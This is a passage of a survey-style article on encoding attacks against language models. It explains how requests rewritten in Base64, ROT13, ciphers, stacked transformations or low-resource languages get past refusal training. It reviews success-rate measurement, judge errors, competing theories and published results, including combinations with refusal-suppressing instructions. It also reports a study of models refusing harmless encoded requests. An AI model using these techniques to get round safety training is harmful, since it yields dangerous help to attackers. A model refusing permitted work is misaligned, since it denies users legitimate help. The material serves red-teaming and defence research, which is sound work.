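# Encoding attacks on language models: stacked transformations and the role of model capability

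## What an encoding attack is and how its success is measured

An encoding attack is a method of getting a language model to answer a request that its developers trained it to refuse. The attacker rewrites the request in a cipher, another language or altered spelling, and sends that version instead. The model has to decode the text to give a useful answer, but decoding it also gives the model what it needs to refuse, so it is not obvious why such attacks should succeed. A more capable model could be more vulnerable because it decodes better, or less vulnerable because it better recognizes the request's intent. The effect of applying several rewrites in a row is also hard to predict, since each one hides the request but makes it harder to decode.

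In pretraining, a language model learns to predict text from a very large and varied collection, and it picks up much that nobody set out to teach it, including foreign languages and common computer encodings. Safety training comes later and covers a narrower range of material. People or other AI systems rate the model's answers, and developers adjust the model to favor the kinds of answers that were preferred. For harmful requests, these are refusals of either the whole request or only its harmful part.

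A jailbreak is an input that gets a safety-trained model to answer a request it learned to refuse. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) describes an attacker who has a forbidden prompt P and submits a modified prompt P′, hoping for an on-topic answer to P. The attacker uses an ordinary chat window, cannot see the model's weights or training data, and cannot change the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions). In an encoding attack, P′ contains P in coded form.

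### Kinds of transformation

A transformation is a rule for rewriting text in a way that a reader who knows the rule can undo. Wei and colleagues sort transformations by whether they act on characters, words or the whole prompt. The table shows some common ones applied to a harmless sentence.

| Level | Transformation | "water the plants" becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Character | ROT13 | jngre gur cynagf |
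| Character | Base64 | d2F0ZXIgdGhlIHBsYW50cw== |
| Character | Leetspeak | w@t3r th3 pl@nts |
| Character | Misspelling | watter teh plantts |
| Word | Reversing each word | retaw eht stnalp |
| Word | Substitution | hydrate the greenery |
| Whole text | Translation into German | gieß die Pflanzen |

ROT13 is a cipher that replaces each letter with the one 13 places further along the alphabet. Base64 is a standard way of writing computer data in letters, digits and a few symbols, with four characters for every three bytes. Leetspeak swaps letters for digits and symbols that look like them.

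*Plentiful Jailbreaks with String Compositions* (Huang, 2024) requires encodings to be strictly reversible, so that undoing the rule returns the original text, apart from small differences such as capitalization. A program can then encode requests and decode answers without human help. Several popular rewrites meet this standard only roughly. A German sentence can have more than one fair English translation, and no fixed rule turns "greenery" back into "plants". When a model answers a translated request poorly, some of the meaning may have been lost before the model read it.

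### Stacking

Stacking means applying several transformations in sequence, each to the output of the one before. For three transformations f1, f2 and f3 and a text s, Huang writes the stack as

g(s) = f3(f2(f1(s)))

and a reader undoes it from the outside in, starting with f3 and ending with f1. The number of transformations is the depth of the stack.

Reversing each word of "water the plants" gives "retaw eht stnalp", and applying ROT13 to that gives "ergnj rug fganyc", a stack of depth two. A reader decodes it by undoing the ROT13 and then reversing each word. These two steps give the same result in either order because ROT13 changes letters and reversal only moves them. Order matters with Base64, which encodes the spaces along with the letters. A word-by-word rule applied afterwards would have only one long string to act on, so Huang puts Base64 after any word-level step.

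Huang's collection has 20 transformations. Without repeats, they form 380 ordered pairs and 6,840 ordered triples, and thousands of these remain after the restrictions on order. A deeper stack is not always harder to read, though. Applying ROT13 twice restores the original text, and a Caesar cipher that shifts letters by three places, followed by ROT13, is equivalent to a single shift of 16 places.

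### Success rate and decoding rate

The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests for which the attack draws an answer that a judge marks unsafe. For a set D of requests, an attack A and a model M, it is

ASR = (1/|D|) × Σ 1[ judge(x, M(A(x))) = unsafe ]

where the sum runs over every request x in D, and the bracket counts as 1 if the judge marks the answer unsafe and 0 if not. If 80 of 320 requests draw unsafe answers, the rate is 25%. The formula assumes one attempt per request. Some studies use a best-of-n count instead, in which one success in n attempts is enough, and the resulting figures are not comparable with single-attempt ones.

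Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) found in *HarmBench* that the limit on how many tokens (word fragments) a model may generate could change the success rate by up to 30% when the judge works by matching phrases. They set the limit at 512 tokens, whereas earlier papers had each chosen their own.

The decoding rate is the share of encoded requests that the model restores to the original text. Some papers call it the recovery rate or the decryption success rate. It matters because a low attack success rate can mean either that the model recognised the request and refused or that it could not read the encoded text.

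Wei and colleagues sent one easy, harmless question (the answer is "unicorn") through every attack as a rough substitute for measuring the decoding rate on the test requests themselves. The results were a poor guide to how models responded to harmful requests. GPT-4 answered the question correctly under ROT13, yet 62% of its responses to harmful requests in ROT13 were neither refusals nor harmful answers. Claude v1.3 failed the question under Base64, but only 6% of its responses to harmful requests in Base64 fell into that group.

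### The test sets

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang et al., 2023) introduced AdvBench, one of two collections of harmful requests that recur throughout this literature. The relevant part is a list of 520 harmful instructions, and an attack succeeds if the target model makes "a reasonable attempt" at carrying one out. A language model wrote the list, and it is repetitive. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu et al., 2024) counted 24 requests for bomb-making instructions in it, so an attack that works on that topic is credited with 24 successes.

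HarmBench, by Mazeika and colleagues, is broader. It contains 510 harmful behaviours, 400 in text and 110 involving images, with 100 of the total set aside for developing methods. Huang used the 320 text behaviours that remained for testing. HarmBench's criteria for success separate a model's willingness from its skill. An attack succeeds if the model clearly tries to write a malicious program, even if the code is broken, but not if the answer is vague or very short. The answer must also be in English or otherwise easy for an English speaker to recognise as a success. This rule is awkward for encoding attacks that also ask for an encoded answer, because someone has to decode the answer before the judge can apply the rule.

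The choice of test set alone can change the result. In *The Missing Compliance Class*, Bin Safi (2026) ran the same nine families of attack on requests from two test sets and scored all the answers with one judge. The model failed to refuse 58.1% of requests from MaliciousInstruct and 42.8% from AdvBench. Part of this gap reflects the sets' different mix of topics. Adjusting for topic shrank the gap to 11.4 points, with a margin of error that included zero.

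### Three outcomes behind one figure

A model may refuse a request, fail to understand it, or answer it, and a single success rate merges these outcomes even though they mean very different things for safety. Wei and colleagues separated them by first asking whether the response refused the harmful content. If it did not, they asked whether it was both harmful and on the topic of the original request. They labelled the remaining responses "unclear", such as a recipe for a bath bomb when the request was for a bomb.

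The difference shows in their 2023 results for 32 harmful requests, with both request and answer in Base64. GPT-4 answered 34% and refused 66%. The weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo answered only 3%, but it also refused only 6%, and the other 91% of its responses were unclear. Nearly all of its apparent safety came from being unable to read Base64, and that protection disappears when a model that reads Base64 better replaces it.

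Translation also produces this third outcome, an invalid answer. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 judged the answers of the open model Llama 3 8B to 315 harmful prompts in each of several languages. It classified 307 of the English answers as safe, 8 as unsafe and none as invalid. In Swahili, it classified 111 as safe, 133 as unsafe and 71 as invalid. A second judge, GPT-4o, classified 94 of the Swahili answers as invalid, so the number of invalid answers depends on which model is judging.

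### Why judges mislabel garbled answers

Tests of this kind produce thousands of answers, too many for most research groups to read, so they use a program to grade them. The crudest programs search for stock refusal phrases and count any answer without one as a successful jailbreak, even if it is garbled. Mazeika and colleagues found that AdvBench's phrase matching agreed with human labels about 70% of the time, compared with 93% for a classifier they had trained for the purpose. A third option is to give grading instructions to a general-purpose language model. Huang, for example, used GPT-4o-mini with HarmBench's instructions.

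Translation attacks supplied an early warning. Yong and colleagues had reported a 43% success rate against GPT-4 from translating requests into Scots Gaelic. When Souly and colleagues tried to reproduce the result, the answers were mostly vacuous or incoherent. They then compared automated judges with human labels on 1,361 answers to a range of jailbreaks, scoring each answer from 0 to 1 for how far it served the attacker. Phrase matching scored answers 0.48 too high on average. It also ranked the jailbreaks roughly backwards, with a rank correlation of −0.39 against the human ordering. Their own judge scores an answer as

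score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

with each quantity between 0 and 1. A refusal scores zero, and so does an answer that is neither specific nor convincing, so gibberish earns nothing for failing to refuse.

Even with more careful instructions, judges can lack a suitable label for garbled answers. Bin Safi gave eight judges the same answers from a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, to 100 encoded requests, and asked them to label each answer as refusal, evasion, compliance or gibberish. The instructions reserved "gibberish" for incoherent text. If a model decodes a request wrongly and answers the resulting question without evasion, its answer is coherent and none of the labels fits. Bin Safi's reference judge found 99 non-refusals and no compliant answers. Across all eight judges, non-refusals ranged from 49 to 100, while compliant answers never exceeded 8. A paper that equates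 success with non-refusal could therefore report a success rate anywhere from 49% to 100% for these answers, depending on the judge, while a paper that requires compliance would report at most 8%.

Judges also make errors unrelated to encoding. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, checked four judges against human labels on 596 answers. HarmBench's classifier caught 97% of the harmful answers, but about 16% of the answers it flagged were harmless. The other three judges, all small general-purpose models, caught only 6% to 65% of the harmful answers. Gao suggests multiplying a reported success rate by the judge's precision, the share of its flags that humans confirm. For the HarmBench classifier, this would lower a reported 40% to about 33%. The correction assumes that precision stays the same across attacks, which is risky for encodings because they produce far more garbled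 text than most attacks do.

Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, report much worse results. They collected 6,642 human labels and found that four other judges, including the HarmBench classifier, performed close to chance. Their sample differs from the one behind the 93% agreement because it includes only answers that one automated judge had already marked as harmful. This excludes the plain refusals that any judge gets right, so their figure describes hard cases and should not be read as an error rate for ordinary answers. Hard cases still matter because they decide whether an attack seems to work. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, likewise found that ambiguous non-refusals were the hardest answers to classify. Six scoring methods built on the same underlying model differed substantially in their agreement with people,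 and the methods that broke the verdict into parts did better than those that asked for one overall judgement.

For these reasons some studies add human checks. Wei and colleagues labelled all their outputs, more than 5,000, by hand because many were obfuscated or contained encoding errors. Bin Safi gave human annotators six labels, including one for answers to a misread request. The main annotator reviewed 39 answers, drawn from all nine attack families, that the reference judge had called evasive, and decided that 13 gave the attacker what the request asked for and 7 were nonsense. Two annotators who labelled the same 40 answers agreed on 85% of them.

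People labelling responses also need to decide what counts as success. HarmBench's criteria are based on whether the model tried to comply, while StrongREJECT's scores measure how much the answer would help. These measures disagree when the jailbreak itself makes answers less accurate, a loss known as the jailbreak tax. Specific but wrong instructions can count as a full success on HarmBench and score low on StrongREJECT.

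## Theories of why refusals may not carry over to encoded text

One explanation for why encoding attacks work is that safety training leaves out encoded text. Another is that decoding takes up capacity the model needs to recognize harm. An opposing view is that the weakness should fade in models that write out the decoded request before answering it.

### Competing objectives and mismatched generalization

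Wei and colleagues traced jailbreaks to two weaknesses in safety training, one of which they called competing objectives. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and avoid harm, and these aims can conflict. An attacker can trigger the conflict with an instruction that looks harmless but leaves little room for a refusal, such as a rule about how the answer must begin. The model must then go against either the instruction or its safety training.

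Wei and colleagues tested whether the content of such instructions mattered by comparing them with altered versions. With no added instruction, GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 3% of their 32 test requests. This rose to 22% when they told it to begin its answer with an enthusiastic opening, and to 6% when the opening was "Hello!". Rules that discouraged refusals led to harmful answers to 25% of the requests, while reversed versions of those rules led to none.

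Encoding attacks mainly exploit the other weakness, mismatched generalization. The hypothesis is that a model's abilities extend to kinds of input that its safety training does not reach. For example, a model that learned Base64 in pretraining can follow instructions written in it, but its safety training probably contained few if any Base64 requests to refuse. The model treats the encoded request like any other instruction because it never learned to refuse requests in that form, so its aims need not conflict for the attack to work.

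The two weaknesses need different fixes. Competing objectives come from what developers optimize for, so Wei and colleagues thought a full fix might mean building human values into pretraining. A gap in what safety training covers looks easier to fix because developers can add encoded requests, but they have to anticipate the encodings.

A single attack can use both mechanisms. The Base64 attack of 2023 worked much better when it also asked for the answer in Base64. Wei and colleagues took this as a sign that the opening of an answer steers the model toward or away from refusing, as it does when an attacker dictates the opening. They acknowledged that their evidence for both hypotheses was indirect. GPT-4 and Claude were proprietary, so outsiders could not check how much encoded text the models' safety training contained.

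### Scale and safety-capability parity

If the mismatched generalization theory is right, larger models will not solve the problem and may make it worse. It had already worsened with Base64 between GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, and Wei and colleagues guessed that GPT-5 might also follow ROT13 reliably. Attackers can also combine each encoding a model learns with the ones it already knows, so the range of inputs that safety training has to cover grows much faster than the list of encodings. However, this argument holds only if developers broaden safety training more slowly than pretraining broadens the model's abilities.

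Wei and colleagues also argued for safety-capability parity, the principle that safety mechanisms must be as sophisticated as the model they protect. A filter that cannot decode Base64 cannot flag a harmful request written in it, and human raters may struggle with encoded text as well. *Unvalidated Trust* (2025) adds that the check must happen at the point where the model reconstructs the hidden intent, because a filter that looks only for suspicious wording will find none in the encoded version.

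Safeguards as capable as the model they protect may be necessary but not sufficient. In *Endless Jailbreaks with Bijection Learning*, Huang, Li and Tang (2024) screened a model's inputs and outputs with a second copy of the same model, and their attack's success rate fell by only 10 percentage points.

*Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) compared seven models and found that the larger ones tended to be harder to attack, contrary to the prediction that they are more exposed. With so few models, the correlation of −0.64 could be chance (p = 0.12). The comparison also pools several families of attack, and parameter count is only a rough guide to how well a model decodes.

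### The overload hypothesis

Huang and colleagues generated random codes, taught them to models in the prompt, and found that attacks generally worked best when the codes were moderately difficult. They attributed this to computational overload. A model conversing in code has to translate, work out an answer and judge whether the request is harmful, all at once. As the code gets harder, translation takes up more of the model's limited computation, and the model does the other tasks worse, including judging harm. If the code gets harder still, the model can no longer answer well either, and the attack fails.

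The overload hypothesis was presented as a departure from mismatched generalization, which depends on what kinds of text appeared in pretraining and safety training. It instead attributes the failure to refuse to how much work the decoding takes. A model could have seen a code in safety training and still fail to refuse if the code were demanding enough.

The rise and fall in success does not show which of the two hypotheses is right, because the harder codes also replaced more letters, which makes a text both harder to decode and less like anything in safety training. *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning* (Rivasseau, 2026) has the same problem with newer models. Those models refused harmful requests when the code changed very few letters, and the point at which they stopped refusing varied from model to model. Rivasseau combines the two hypotheses,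 proposing that when a task is unfamiliar and hard enough, the model's safety training fails while its earlier training to be helpful still works.

Two other papers offer overload as an explanation but do not isolate it. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, suggest that complex jailbreaks compete with reasoning for the same capacity, but say they did not test this. Shida, Imai and Kansa (2026), in *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment*, combined persuasive framings, without encodings, against OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b. The success rate rose from 14.3% (one of seven harm categories) to 71.4% (five of seven). They attribute the rise to saturation of the model's reasoning, but also count it as support for mismatched generalization. A combination of known tricks can be both new to a model and demanding, and their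 experiment did not vary novelty and difficulty separately.

The most detailed evidence for overload comes from pictures of text. In *Hard to Read, Easy to Jailbreak*, Song, Han and colleagues (2026) turned 770 harmful requests, each inside a role-play framing, into images at different resolutions. The models almost never complied at the lowest resolutions, where they could not read the text. At the highest resolutions, they complied about as often as they did with ordinary text. At intermediate resolutions, they could still read most of the text but complied more often. Claude Sonnet 4.5 complied with none of the requests as ordinary text but with 42.9% at its most vulnerable resolution, where it still read 92% of the characters correctly.

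Song and colleagues then trained probes, which are simple classifiers, to tell harmful text from harmless using a model's internal activity. The probes detected harm in the early layers when images were sharp, but only in deeper layers when they were blurred. They infer that deciphering a blurred image uses up the early layers' capacity. However, they trained the probes only on ordinary text, so the delay may just mean that the model takes more layers to represent a blurred image as it would ordinary text.

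Their remedy is open to the same doubt. Having models transcribe the image, then judge its safety, and only then respond brought refusals back. Doing the tasks one at a time would relieve an overload, but it also means the model checks the safety of plain text, which safety training covers.

Telling the hypotheses apart requires a code that is new to the model but easy to use. Li, Sovrano and colleagues (2026) came close to this in *LLM Alignment–Utility Asymmetry under Semantic-Preserving Transformations*. They chose simple letter substitutions so that decoding would take little reasoning, and taught them to models by further training or by examples in the prompt. They then compared plain and encoded text on both ordinary skills and harmful answers, using 100 AdvBench requests to test for harmful answers.

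After further training, GPT-4.1 mini solved 83% of a set of school mathematics problems in plain text and 88% in encoded text, but its rate of harmful answers rose from 13.3% to 74.3%. Gemini 3 Flash learned the encoding from examples in the prompt. Its mathematics score changed by 2 points, while its rate of harmful answers rose from 2.3% to 43.0%. Claude 4 Sonnet's rate rose less, from 0% to 12%.

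Decoding probably did not use up these models' capacity, since that should have hurt their mathematics too. Part of the rise for GPT-4.1 mini could come from its additional training data, which included some encoded harmful examples. But Li and colleagues also trained Llama 3 8B on harmless encoded text alone, and it then gave harmful answers to 40.3% of encoded requests and 1.7% of plain ones. As mismatched generalization predicts, the model learned to work in the new code, but its refusals carried over only partly.

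Other trained behavior weakened in the same way. Gemini 3 Flash sided with a user's view over the correct answer 68.7% of the time in encoded text, compared with 52.0% in plain text. It also picked stereotyped answers to ambiguous questions 15.7% of the time, compared with 2.0% in plain text.

Li and colleagues show that refusals can fail without much sign of overload, but overload may still add to the effect when codes are hard. Even a simple code can be hard for some models. One of the small models, Qwen2.5-7B, scored 75% on plain mathematics problems but under 5% on encoded ones, and its rate of harmful answers rose to 67%.

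### Restoring the plain text first

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer. If those steps include the decoded request, the model's context contains the kind of text it learned to refuse, and the model finishes decoding before it decides whether to refuse. In that case, a model that is better at decoding should be safer, because it recovers the harmful request more reliably.

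OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) illustrates this with o1, an early reasoning model. OpenAI taught o1 the text of its safety policies and trained it to reason about them before answering. In the published example, a user sends o1 a request in ROT13 along with instructions meant to make it comply. The model decodes the request letter by letter in its reasoning, notes that the user is trying to trick it, checks the policy and refuses. OpenAI presented its results as an example of capability gains that also improve safety. A single chosen example shows that a model can respond this way, but not how often it does.

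Rivasseau reports a similar result for newer models. With reasoning switched on, they wrote out the decoded request in plain English, and the encoding alone no longer got past their safety training.

However, visible reasoning may not be what determines whether a model refuses. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, studied four open-weight reasoning models with 7 to 20 billion parameters. They trained a classifier on each model's internal state at the first token of its reasoning to predict whether the model would eventually refuse. The classifier scored between 0.84 and 0.95, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Once the model had written about 20% of its reasoning, the outcome rarely changed. Turning reasoning on changed the usual outcome for at most 30% of requests, and no model became better at both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless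 ones.

Ri and colleagues did not study encoded requests, so their result may not apply to them. If a model decides equally early whether to refuse an encoded request, it would do so before the plain text appears in its reasoning, and decoding the request might then come too late to change the decision. But the early decision may depend on readable text, in which case the model would have to decide later.

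*Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (2025) reports that long stretches of harmless reasoning weaken the internal signals behind a refusal. Decoding several layers of encoded text could plausibly have the same effect.

### What each account predicts

The table sets out what should happen to refusals under each account, assuming that the model can decode the text at all.

| Case | Mismatched generalization | Overload | Plain text restored first |
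|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar cipher | Refusals weaken if safety training left the cipher out | Refusals mostly hold, since decoding is easy | Refusals hold |
| New cipher | Refusals weaken once the model learns the code, even an easy one | Refusals weaken only if the code is hard to use | Refusals hold if the model decodes before answering |
| Deeper stack | Refusals weaken as the text grows less familiar, then level off | Refusals weaken further with each demanding layer | Refusals hold, but decoding errors increase |
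| Larger model | More exposed, unless safety training broadens too | Safer against a given code, but open to harder ones | Safer |
| Visible reasoning | Refusals return once the plain text appears | Refusals improve, unless the reasoning itself becomes a burden | Refusals return |

Visible reasoning should help under all three accounts, so it is a poor way to tell them apart. An easy new cipher is a better test, and Li and colleagues' results with one are better explained by mismatched generalization than by overload.

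The assumption that the model can decode the text is often false, particularly for new ciphers. *Should LLM Safety Be More Than Refusing Harmful Instructions?* (2025) concludes from tests on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two versions of GPT-4o that models can decrypt text only if the encryption method appears in their pretraining data. Huang and colleagues had got around this limit by putting worked examples of a code in the prompt. In Rivasseau's tests, GPT-4 and Gemini 2.5 produced only gibberish when asked to communicate in a new code, but later models could do it. Zhu and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.5 decoded several ciphers that the weaker Haiku 4.5 could not. A larger model can therefore be more vulnerable simply because it can decode more ciphers, even if it is just as likely as a smaller one to refuse the requests it decodes.

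### A two-factor model

A simple formula keeps decoding and refusing apart:

success = (chance of decoding) × (chance of not refusing, given decoding)

Suppose a model undoes each layer of a stack with the same chance p, independently of the others. At depth d it decodes the whole request with chance p^d. If r(d) is its chance of not refusing a decoded request at that depth, then

success(d) = p^d × r(d)

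The numbers below are invented. They describe two models whose refusals weaken quickly over the first few layers of encoding and then level off. The weaker decoder has a 0.6 probability of undoing each layer, and the stronger one has a 0.95 probability.

| Depth | Chance of not refusing | Success, weaker decoder | Success, stronger decoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.14 | 0.36 |
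| 3 | 0.60 | 0.13 | 0.51 |
| 4 | 0.65 | 0.08 | 0.53 |
| 5 | 0.66 | 0.05 | 0.51 |

Success peaks at depth 2 for the weaker decoder and at depth 4 for the stronger one. An extra layer helps the attacker only if r(d+1)/r(d), the growth in the chance of not refusing, is greater than 1/p. For the weaker decoder, that chance has to grow by more than two thirds to make up for the added decoding errors. It grows eightfold from depth 1 to depth 2, but only by half from depth 2 to depth 3. For the stronger decoder, it has to grow by just over 5%, which happens with the fourth layer but not the fifth.

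Now suppose the chance of not refusing stays at 0.05 at every depth, as it would if the model always restored the plain text and applied its ordinary refusal. Stacking then only lowers the success rate, from 0.03 at depth 1 to 0.004 at depth 5 for the weaker decoder, and from 0.048 to 0.039 for the stronger one.

If two models refuse equally often, attacks succeed more often at every depth on the model that decodes better. But if the stronger decoder's chance of not refusing stays at 0.05 while the weaker one's follows the table, the stronger model is safer. Its attack success rate peaks at about 0.05, compared with 0.14 for the weaker model. The effect of capability therefore depends on whether refusals improve along with decoding.

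The same success rate can also have opposite causes. In the table, the weaker decoder at depth 5 and the stronger decoder at depth 1 both have a success rate of 0.05. The weaker decoder fails to decode 92% of the requests, while the stronger one decodes 95% of them and refuses nearly all.

The formula covers only one attempt per request and does not account for how useful the answer is. It also treats layers as equally hard and independent, although some transformations cancel each other out and an error in an outer layer can garble everything inside it.

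Partial decoding is a more serious omission, because the formula counts a request as either decoded or lost. Li and colleagues scrambled their coded text by adding, deleting or replacing characters in Llama 3 8B's input. With 20% deletions, the model solved 18.7% of the coded mathematics problems and gave harmful answers to 18.0% of the harmful requests. With 20% insertions, it solved 10.0% of the problems but gave harmful answers to 60.7% of the requests. A model may understand enough of a request to respond harmfully without recovering the details it would need to solve a mathematics problem.

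The formula also assumes that a refusal is a response to harmful content. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested four small open models on matching sets of harmful and harmless requests written in homoglyphs (characters that look like ordinary letters but have different computer codes). Llama-3.1-8B refused 99% of both the harmful and the harmless requests, compared with 92% and 10% respectively in plain text. All four models could decode at least 88% of homoglyph text, so inability to read it does not explain the refusals.

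Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the lost distinction in two of the models to the surrounding prompt, which introduced the text as encoded, because the prompt had much the same effect when the text was unaltered. A model that refuses anything in an unusual format would have a high, flat refusal rate, and so would a model that decodes each request and recognizes the harm. Researchers can tell the two apart only by also testing harmless requests in the same encoding.

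## Tests of single encodings on weaker and stronger models

The most direct way to test how capability affects these attacks is to send the same encoded requests to a weaker and a stronger model and compare the answers. In the first such tests, in 2023, the stronger model usually gave more harmful answers because the weaker one could not decode the requests. Models have since become much better at reading common encodings, but developers have also had time to guard against attacks that use them.

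### Base64 and other simple codes in 2023

Wei and colleagues chose requests that developers could already have trained their models against. Sixteen of their 32 requests came from OpenAI's report on GPT-4, and they adapted the other 16 from Anthropic's collection of test attacks. They ran 30 attack methods in spring 2023 and scored the results using the hand labels described earlier.

The table shows results for the Base64 attack and three cut-down versions of it. Each cell gives the percentage of harmful answers, with the percentage of unclear ones in brackets. The rest were refusals.

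| Version | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request, no attack | 3 (3) | 0 (0) | 3 (0) |
| Request and answer in Base64 | 34 (0) | 38 (6) | 3 (91) |
| Only the request in Base64 | 9 (3) | 0 (3) | 0 (47) |
| Only the answer in Base64 | 6 (0) | 3 (3) | 0 (91) |
| Request in Base64, no instructions | 16 (3) | 3 (3) | 0 (100) |

The full attack drew 11 harmful answers from GPT-4 and 12 from Claude v1.3. Encoding only the request drew three from GPT-4 and none from Claude, and encoding only the answer drew two from GPT-4 and one from Claude. With 32 requests, GPT-4's rate of 34% has a 95% confidence interval of about 20% to 52%. This is precise enough to separate GPT-4 from GPT-3.5 Turbo, but the partial versions of the attack differ by too few requests to rank.

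GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals are harder to interpret. It refused 53% of the Base64 requests when it was allowed to answer in plain text, but the labels do not show whether it refused because it recognized harm or because it could not read the text.

Other encodings worked less well than Base64. With ROT13, GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 16% of requests and Claude v1.3 to 3%, and most of the remaining responses were unclear. GPT-4 answered five ROT13 requests and refused seven, a proportion similar to that for Base64, so its main difficulty with ROT13 seems to have been reading it.

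Leetspeak is easy to read, but GPT-4 refused 84% of the requests written in it and Claude v1.3 refused all of them. Leetspeak looks a lot like English, so safety training may have carried over to it more easily than to Base64.

GPT-4 was more vulnerable than GPT-3.5 Turbo only to attacks that GPT-3.5 Turbo could not follow. AIM, a popular role-play prompt that needs no decoding, got harmful answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo on 97% of requests, from GPT-4 on 75% and from Claude v1.3 on none.

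Wei and colleagues' most successful attacks, which they called "combination" attacks, each contained a single transformation, so their depth was one. The simplest joined Base64 to a scripted opening and to instructions that discourage refusal. Under this attack, GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 56% of requests and Claude v1.3 to 66%. The largest added rules about style and format and reached 94% and 81%, with similar results on a second set of 317 requests. These results show that an encoding works better alongside pressure not to refuse, but they don't show what a second layer of encoding would do.

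### Whole conversations in cipher

Yuan, Jiao and colleagues (2023), in *GPT-4 Is Too Smart to Be Safe*, tried a wider range of codes with a method called CipherChat. They prompted the model to converse in a given code, and included an explanation of the code and three encoded examples of unsafe exchanges. The model replied in the same code, and an ordinary program decoded the reply. They tested GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 on 199 requests in each of 11 areas, in Chinese and English, and used GPT-4 to judge whether the answers were unsafe.

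For requests about crime, they also checked 50 answers per code by hand and counted an answer as valid if it was natural and relevant to the request. The table gives the results for these requests. ASCII here means writing each character as its computer code number, so "water" becomes 119 97 116 101 114. UTF and Unicode are similar schemes that also cover Chinese. A dash means the model produced hardly any valid answers in that code.

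| Language and code | GPT-3.5 Turbo valid | GPT-3.5 Turbo unsafe | GPT-4 valid | GPT-4 unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, Morse | 0% | – | 86% | 55.3% |
| English, Caesar | 0% | – | 94% | 73.4% |
| English, ASCII | 48% | 37.2% | 100% | 68.3% |
| Chinese, UTF | 52% | 39.2% | 98% | 46.2% |
| Chinese, Unicode | 72% | 26.6% | 98% | 10.7% |

Yuan and colleagues concluded that more powerful models are generally less safe in cipher. The raw figures mostly support this, with Chinese Unicode as the exception. But the unsafe percentages count invalid answers in the total, which makes a model that often produces gibberish look safer. Dividing the unsafe share by the valid share gives a rough estimate of how often each model's valid answers were unsafe: about 78% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 68% for GPT-4 in ASCII, 75% and 47% in UTF, and 37% and 11% in Unicode. By this estimate, GPT-4 was safer in all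 three codes that both models could use.

This correction is crude, since it rests on 50 answers per code and assumes that the unsafe answers were valid. It also covers only crime, one of the 11 areas. Across all 11, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave unsafe answers to ASCII prompts 23.7% of the time and GPT-4 did so 72.1% of the time. That gap is wider than for crime alone, but validity was not checked in the other ten areas.

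A bigger difficulty is that CipherChat tests more than encoding. When Yuan and colleagues replaced the unsafe examples with harmless ones, the share of GPT-4's answers that were unsafe fell from 68.3% to 2.0% in ASCII. The drop was smaller in Caesar cipher (73.4% to 25.6%) and Morse (55.3% to 39.7%). A version with no encoding, which told the model it was an expert in a code and showed it unsafe examples in plain English, produced unsafe answers 70.9% of the time. The same examples without any mention of a code produced them 1.0% of the time.

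Yuan and colleagues also tested other models, and these results fit the title of their paper less well. Claude 2 gave valid ASCII answers 96% of the time, and none of them were unsafe. The results for Llama 2, an open model from Meta, could not show whether refusals changed with scale, because the versions with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters all failed to converse in Caesar cipher and only the smallest gave any valid answers in ASCII, at 6%.

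### Translation into low-resource languages

A language can work like a code if the model was trained on enough of it to understand a request but had little safety training in it. Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023) tested this in *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*. They translated AdvBench's 520 requests into 12 languages with Google's translation service, translated GPT-4's answers back, and labelled them by hand with the same three outcomes as Wei and colleagues.

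GPT-4 gave harmful answers to about 1% of the requests in English, but its results were very different for the four languages with the least available text.

| Language | Harmful | Refused | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zulu | 53% | 17% | 30% |
| Scots Gaelic | 43% | 45% | 12% |
| Hmong | 29% | 5% | 67% |
| Guarani | 16% | 18% | 66% |

None of the other languages had an attack success rate above 14%, and Italian, at 0.6%, was slightly safer than English. For the paper's headline figure of 79%, a request counted as broken if the attack succeeded in any of the four low-resource languages, so that figure is not comparable with those for a single encoding.

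Hmong is the clearest example of a model failing both to refuse requests and to understand them. GPT-4 refused only 5% of the Hmong requests, but two thirds of its responses were unclear. Sometimes it just named the language or translated the request into English. Other times it misread the request, such as by mistaking a computer "script" for a theater script. If GPT-4 had understood Hmong better without refusing more often, the share of harmful answers could have been much higher.

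The harmful answers were also less detailed than those from the AIM role-play, which Yong and colleagues attribute to GPT-4's weaker command of these languages. Souly and colleagues' failure to get useful answers in Scots Gaelic is consistent with this explanation. However, the Swahili results for Llama 3 8B described earlier show that the underlying weakness was not unique to GPT-4.

### Asking for an encoded answer

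The Base64 results suggested that an encoded answer helps the attack, at least in models that can write one. Gibbs, Kosak-Hine and colleagues (2024) tested this on eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta in *Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models*. They replaced the key words in AdvBench requests with unrelated words and gave the model a list of the substitutions. In their harmless example, "build an interesting birdhouse" stands for "write an academic paper". Some prompts also asked for the answer in a Caesar cipher.

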